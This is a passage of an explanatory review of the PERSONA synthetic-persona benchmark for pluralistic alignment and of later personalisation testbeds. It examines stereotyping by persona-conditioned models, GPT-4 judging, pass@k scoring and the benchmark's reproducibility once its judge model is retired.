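Suppose that 30% of a group of Democrats oppose abortion. A model that gives every Democrat the typical Democratic view will be right about 70% of them, but it will have removed the disagreement within the group. This is a serious fault in a tool for studying pluralism, because a chatbot tested on such a population could score very well just by learning what Democrats and Republicans typically like. Personalisation is most useful for people whose party label misdescribes them, and the test would include none of them.

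The flattening may be worst for minorities. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 756 self-descriptions from 126 Americans with answers to the same six questions from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which played 1,512 matching personas. People of every race wrote mostly about work, family and daily life. The personas dwelt on race, with words such as "heritage" and "resilience", and the Hispanic ones kept mentioning their "abuela" (grandmother). When the prompt gave only the person's race, the answers of Asian personas scored 1.11 for variety, compared with 1.86 for Asian people, and those of white personas scored 1.68, compared with 1.92 for white people. The stereotypes were usually flattering, which makes them easy to overlook. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tone of the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the people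 they were modelled on.

PERSONA avoids the crudest stereotyping, since its profiles are lists of traits and its revision prompt forbids explicit references to them. This keeps "abuela" out of the answers, but it doesn't stop GPT-4 from assuming that a Hispanic user cares most about family and heritage, and writing accordingly. A good average score could also hide the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, 2026) found that adding a persona changed the answers to most survey questions very little, but distorted them disproportionately for a few questions and for underrepresented groups.

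PERSONA is fairly clear about whom it represents compared with similar work. *Whose Personae?* reviewed 63 studies, including PERSONA, and found that 27 aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", whereas Castricato and colleagues name the United States and start from its census. The review also found that 38 of the studies used entirely artificial interactions. PERSONA gives the judge a list of traits, which is hard to defend as realistic because no real user introduces themselves that way.

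### Can an unfaithful testbed still be useful?

Zollo and colleagues give the best reply to these criticisms, though in defence of their own testbed, PersonalLLM. They compare it to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers developed modern image recognition, and do not claim that its simulated users faithfully depict people. Hardly anyone needs a program that can tell 120 breeds of dog apart, but the task was hard enough that methods which improved on it also improved on useful ones. By the same reasoning, a method that adapts well to PERSONA's 1,586 invented people may adapt well to real people, even if no real person resembles any of the invented ones.

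PRISM-X provides some evidence for this. GPT-4o was poor at picking an individual's favourite model, but its overall scores for the models correlated almost perfectly with the participants' (0.99 with the real transcripts and 0.98 with its own conversations). Random errors can cancel out in this way. For example, after its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first in its prompt as the best 44.9% of the time, and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. This made many individual judgments wrong, but it gave no model an overall advantage because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order.

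However, the correlation covers only four models, and some of the differences between them were large. The closest contest was between a model tuned to each participant's own past ratings and one tuned to everybody's ratings together. Participants slightly preferred the personalised model, while GPT-4o, reading the same transcripts, preferred the one tuned to everybody's ratings. A testbed for pluralistic alignment has to get this comparison right, but small errors can change the result when two models are this close.

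The ImageNet analogy also has a weakness, because PERSONA's labels are GPT-4's guesses about people who don't exist. Some of ImageNet's labels were wrong, but they described real photographs, whose contents didn't depend on any program's judgment. On PERSONA, a method that makes the same guesses as GPT-4 will score well even where those guesses are stereotypes, and a method that has learned how much real Democrats differ may lose points for it. The analogy is safest for testing whether a model can use the information in a profile at all, since that requires only consistent labels. It is much weaker for choosing between two methods that both use the profile but draw different conclusions from it.

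It is weaker still for methods that get to know users by asking them questions, which Castricato and colleagues also want to support. In PRISM-X, simulated users recited their profiles and volunteered more about their values and experiences than real participants did, so a chatbot needs very little skill to learn about such users. On a scale from 1 to 10, they scored 3.62 for repeating their own details, compared with 1.36 for people. They were also much more inclined to agree with the chatbot.

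Some of these problems can be fixed. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence in each guess, and where it gave at least 80 out of 100, it was right 80.4% of the time on OpinionQA and 90.8% on PRISM. These were only 16% and 12% of the cases, so a version of PERSONA that kept only confident judgments would need many more questions, but it could leave out guesses such as a ten-year-old's opinion on tax policy. Kirk and colleagues describe their own GPT-4o simulation as relatively naive and point to newer simulators trained on records of people's behavior. Better simulators would still need to be checked against real people's answers. Kirk and colleagues have released their paired human and simulated data, which makes that check much easier than it was when PERSONA appeared.

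## How PERSONA Bench scores models, and what it found

PERSONA Bench is the software that tests chatbots on the personas. A model has to write its own answer for a particular persona, which GPT-4 grades, whereas on the preference pairs it only has to pick one of two finished answers. Castricato and colleagues released the code under an open-source licence in 2024.

### How GPT-4 grades an answer

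Suppose the software draws the retired Filipino-American manager and a question about whether the United States should admit more immigrants. The tested model receives the question, usually with her profile, and writes an answer. GPT-4, which is given her profile, then checks whether the answer still needs revision to be subtly personalised for her. If it doesn't, the answer passes. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass.

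An answer can fail because it is too generic, such as an overview of immigration policy that would suit anybody, or because it is too obviously tailored to the persona, such as one that opens with "As an immigrant yourself, you know that...". A passing answer might give more space to how long families wait for visas, without mentioning that the persona was born abroad.

Participants in the human study chose the better of two answers, whereas the critic judges whether a single answer is good enough, so the study did not test that kind of judgment. Castricato and colleagues report no comparison between the critic's verdicts and people's. In *FSPO* (2026), a later paper on personalisation that Finn also co-wrote, Singh, Hsu and colleagues found that scoring single answers against a rubric was noisy and inaccurate, and compared answers in pairs instead. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has since used synthetic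 dialogues to study whether model judges can recognise appropriate use of a profile.

The software can run the test under four conditions, which differ in what information the tested model is given and what it does before it answers. "Chain of thought" means the model writes out its reasoning first.

| Condition | What the tested model does | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Answers the question alone | About 5% of answers pass |
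| Profile | Reads the profile and answers at once | Accounts conflict |
| Profile with chain of thought | Reads the profile, reasons, then answers | Accounts conflict |
| Profile summarised first | Picks out the relevant parts of the profile, then answers | Best for every model |

### The other tests in the package

According to SynthLabs' documentation, *PERSONA Bench*, the package also applies the leave-one-out analysis to a model's score and adds an intersection test, which compares groups such as men and women aged 18 to 34. The intersection test could show that a model serves most people well but a minority badly, which an average score would hide, but it needs a lot of data. About one American in nine is a man aged 18 to 34, so a run of 700 answers would include roughly 80 from this group, enough to measure the model's pass rate for them to within about 11 percentage points. A group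 a tenth of that size would supply only eight answers, and changing one verdict would move the pass rate by more than 12 points.

Another test, "comparison", seems the best designed. It uses pairs of personas with a known difference and questions that should get a different answer for each persona, then compares the model's answers with reference answers. A model that gave everyone the same answer could not match both references. SynthLabs calls this its most reliable test, but offers it only through its own online API. SynthLabs doesn't explain in the documentation who decided on the reference answers, and the published paper doesn't include the test.

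### What the 2024 runs showed

Castricato and colleagues compared the four conditions on 700 questions, spread at random over 1,000 personas. Without a profile, about 5% of answers passed, almost regardless of the model's size or ability. This makes sense, since even a more capable model can't tailor an answer to someone it knows nothing about.

Generic answers may satisfy more users than the 5% suggests, because a critic that looks for ways to tailor an answer will usually find one, even if the user would have been satisfied without it. The paper also reports no control in which the critic grades answers written for the wrong persona. If many of those passed, the critic would be rewarding the general style of personalised answers rather than their fit to the user.

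The PERSONA paper is inconsistent about whether chain of thought helped. According to the text, it at first lowered scores, "often to quite detrimental levels", but according to the caption of the chart showing these results, it beat direct answers. The text is probably more reliable, because Castricato and colleagues go on to look for an explanation of the drop. The tested models predate those trained to reason at length before answering, so neither version is a good guide to current models.

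Their first explanation was that when a model reasons about the profile, it starts reciting it, and the critic marks the answer down as unsubtle. They had GPT-4o check 3,000 questions and answers, and it judged 36% of the answers unsubtle with chain of thought and 33% without. They call the difference negligible. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve if the answers were split evenly between the two conditions, or about one time in seventy if there were 3,000 in each. Either way, three points cannot explain a large drop in the score. The more striking result is that GPT-4o judged about a third of the answers unsubtle in both conditions.

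Every model tested did best when it summarised the profile before answering. The model picks out the facts that matter for the question, so they appear just before its answer. For a question about immigration, it might keep the manager's birthplace and party and leave out her gardening. This was the most practical finding for anyone building a personalised chatbot, because it requires only a change of prompt.

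GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, then compared the summaries with the full profiles to find what was missing. The summaries most often dropped age and lifestyle, and different models tended to drop the same attributes. Castricato and colleagues suggest that these attributes were the least relevant to PRISM's questions. That is plausible for lifestyle, but dropping age from the ten-year-old's profile would remove the main reason to answer her differently. GPT-4o-mini also rated no summary as equivalent to its full profile for the purposes of the question. The team treated this as a sanity check, but a perfect summary would have been equivalent, so either the summaries lost something relevant or GPT-4o-mini was too strict.

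There appears to be no published run of PERSONA Bench on models released in 2025 or 2026, so these scores are best treated as historical. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, has the most similar aim. It describes tests of more recent models with personas of varying backgrounds, in which some models' results drifted from the baseline by almost 12 percent. This drift shows that a model reacts to the persona, but not that it serves the persona better.

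### Why sixteen attempts flatter a model

Castricato and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts passes, for up to 16 attempts. They gave the models the profile and had them use chain of thought. Llama 3 70B did better at 16 attempts than every OpenAI model tested, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were among the worst.

A score at 16 attempts is much higher than most readers would expect from the quality of a single answer. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of passing, then

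pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Without a profile, the pass rate p is 5%, so pass@16 is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A model given no information about its users could in principle appear to succeed more than half the time on this measure, even though it fails 19 out of 20 attempts.

That figure is an upper limit for an average pass rate of 5%, because pass@16 is lower when some cases are easier than others. If the same 5% of cases passed every time and the rest never did, pass@16 would still be 5%. The measure therefore depends on how varied a model's attempts are as well as their quality. Suppose one model always passes half of the cases and always fails the other half, while a second has a 10% chance on every case. With one attempt, the first scores 50% and the second 10%, but with sixteen, the first still scores 50% while the second scores 81%. Llama 3's lead may mean that it personalises better, or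 only that its sixteen answers differ more from one another.

More attempts also give the critic more chances to pass a bad answer. If the critic passed 5% of bad answers at random, a model that never personalised anything would also score 56%.

Castricato and colleagues chose pass@16 because some products generate several answers and pick the best. It shows how well such a product could do if it always picked the right answer for its user. In practice, the product would need a judge that has as much information about the user as PERSONA's critic does, and ordinary chatbots show only one answer.

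### What kind of pluralism the score measures

PERSONA Bench gives a model a description of one person and tests whether the model can answer accordingly. This test is closest to steerable pluralism. A high score would not show that a single answer from the model covers the range of reasonable views, or that its answers together match the spread of opinion in a population.

The benchmark may even penalise a model for covering several views. Asked about immigration, a model could set out the main arguments on each side and leave the manager to decide, which many people would consider the right way to handle a political question. But a critic looking for signs of personalisation could well send the answer back for revision, because the same text would equally suit a conservative rancher.

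Even as a measure of steerability, the test is narrow. The tested model gets the whole profile at once, so it does not have to find out who it is talking to, and no persona ever corrects it. The score therefore measures how well a model uses the information it is given about a user, which is only part of what a personal assistant has to do. The summarising result shows that some models still struggle to pick out the relevant facts.

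### What happens when the judge is retired

The paper's subtitle calls PERSONA a "reproducible testbed". To keep conditions the same for everyone, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 both write the preference data and grade new models. Conditions stay the same only while GPT-4 remains unchanged and available. Zollo and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 in their rival testbed because it was expensive and opaque, and its behaviour could change over time.

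OpenAI has since scheduled three versions of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-turbo) and one of GPT-3.5 to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecation notice*. They will then stop accepting requests through OpenAI's standard API. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, the model that checked answers for subtlety. The PERSONA paper does not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, although *Whose Personae?* includes reproducibility in its checklist for persona studies.

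Parts of PERSONA will remain usable after GPT-4 is retired. The preference pairs are a fixed file, so researchers can keep testing whether a reward model predicts their labels. They can also edit the open-source code to use another critic, but the new scores would not be comparable with those from 2024, since a stricter critic, for example, would lower every model's score. To address this, researchers could rerun Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, with the new critic and report new models' scores relative to it.

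The comparison test is more fragile because it depends on SynthLabs' service. By default, the package connects to a server whose address includes the word "development". It is unclear whether that server is still running, and without it nobody outside the company can run the test.

### What later projects took from PERSONA

Later researchers have made more use of PERSONA's way of simulating preferences than of its benchmark. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces PReF, a method that treats each user's taste as a weighted mixture of shared scoring functions, much as Zollo and colleagues built their simulated users. PReF can estimate a new user's weights from only a few choices. But it learns the shared functions from data instead of using existing reward models. That requires several people to judge the same answers, and PRISM has too few such cases.

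The PReF team used an improved version of PERSONA's protocol to fill the gap. They took 2,262 controversial questions from PRISM and had a small open model revise one answer to each. GPT-4o then played 50 PRISM participants per question and chose between the original and the revision, which produced about 110,000 preferences. The profiles described real people, and the preferences came from the simulated users' actual choices instead of assumed labels. The team's printed prompts also leave out PERSONA's instruction to make the revision shorter.

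After a new simulated user had made ten choices, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time, according to a model judge. Using more than about six scoring functions brought little benefit. This could mean that human taste is simpler than it looks, but it also fits the evidence that simulated people are too alike. In a test with 28 real volunteers, PReF's answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's standard ones. However, this result doesn't validate PERSONA's protocol, because the team had learned the scoring functions for that test from a different synthetic dataset, built on traits such as formality and humour.

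Singh and colleagues' method, FSPO, trains a model to infer a user's taste from a few of that user's choices. They followed PERSONA Bench and PRISM in designing one of their tasks, but created their own 1,500 personas from age, gender and location. They argue that neither dataset had been shown to produce models that personalise effectively.

They also dealt with a problem that affects PERSONA's profiles, which often don't determine which answer a persona would prefer. When a profile left the choice open, a model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the profile that justified it. Later labels had to agree with that detail. The uncertainty of the labels fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where 0.69 is a coin toss and 0 is certainty. This makes the personas consistent, which helps training, but an invented detail is no more likely to be true of a real person.

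They then tested the trained model on 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each person first chose between pairs of answers, and then compared personalised answers with others on 11 new questions. People preferred FSPO's answers to those of the original model 68% of the time, and to those of a model with simpler training 72% of the time. With simulated users, versions of FSPO had beaten the original model in 81% to 90% of comparisons. FSPO therefore helped with real people too, though less than the simulated results suggested.

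This is the best evidence so far that training on invented users can help real ones, but it covers only harmless questions about topics like hobbies and travel. Singh and colleagues left out questions about values, partly because of the risk of echo chambers, but Castricato's team built PERSONA for those questions.

### Benchmarks based on real people

Other researchers have replaced the invented profiles with information about real people. *MPTA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) built personas from people's answers to three large surveys: the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the General Social Survey. A persona's religion and politics then come from the same person, so no model has to guess which beliefs go together. The paper found that models which looked truthful and safe on average did worse for some subgroups. The surveys are updated regularly, so the personas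 can be too. But the survey respondents have not rated chatbots' answers, so researchers still have to predict which answers they would like.

*SynthesizeMe!* (2025) takes the opposite approach and infers personas from real users' choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real users' past questions and lists of what each user wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's wishes and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met those wishes. The answers written to meet them averaged at least 4.84, and the others at most 1.49.

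The best of the reward models and chatbots that Ma and colleagues tested picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its strongest subject area, which they take as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation. But in the main test the models did not see the user's profile. If the two answers differed only in personal fit, a model without the profile should score about 50%. Scores well above that suggest that many of the preferred answers were better overall, and the annotators did rate them as more helpful (4.89 to 4.97, against 4.30 to 4.55). Their benchmark has real users but shares a weakness with PERSONA's pairs, since a model can often pick the preferred answer without knowing whom it is for.

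Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) make the most direct comparison of real and invented profiles in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*. They had a language model turn people's posts on the social network Bluesky into 826 short biographies. They then trained one version of each of five open models on data generated from these biographies, and another on data from purely synthetic profiles. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the Bluesky versions were better at predicting which films, books and news stories real users liked. The synthetic profiles came from simple prompts without census data, so they were probably less varied than PERSONA's.

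For open-ended questions, Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Anyone can download and keep this model, which avoids PERSONA's dependence on a closed judge. But the model had also extracted the profiles and written the training data, so it was partly grading its own work. A human study found that its scores were close to people's. The Bluesky profiles did not improve predictions of preferences on PRISM, which Li and colleagues attribute to the detail lost in fitting the biographies into PRISM's fixed categories.
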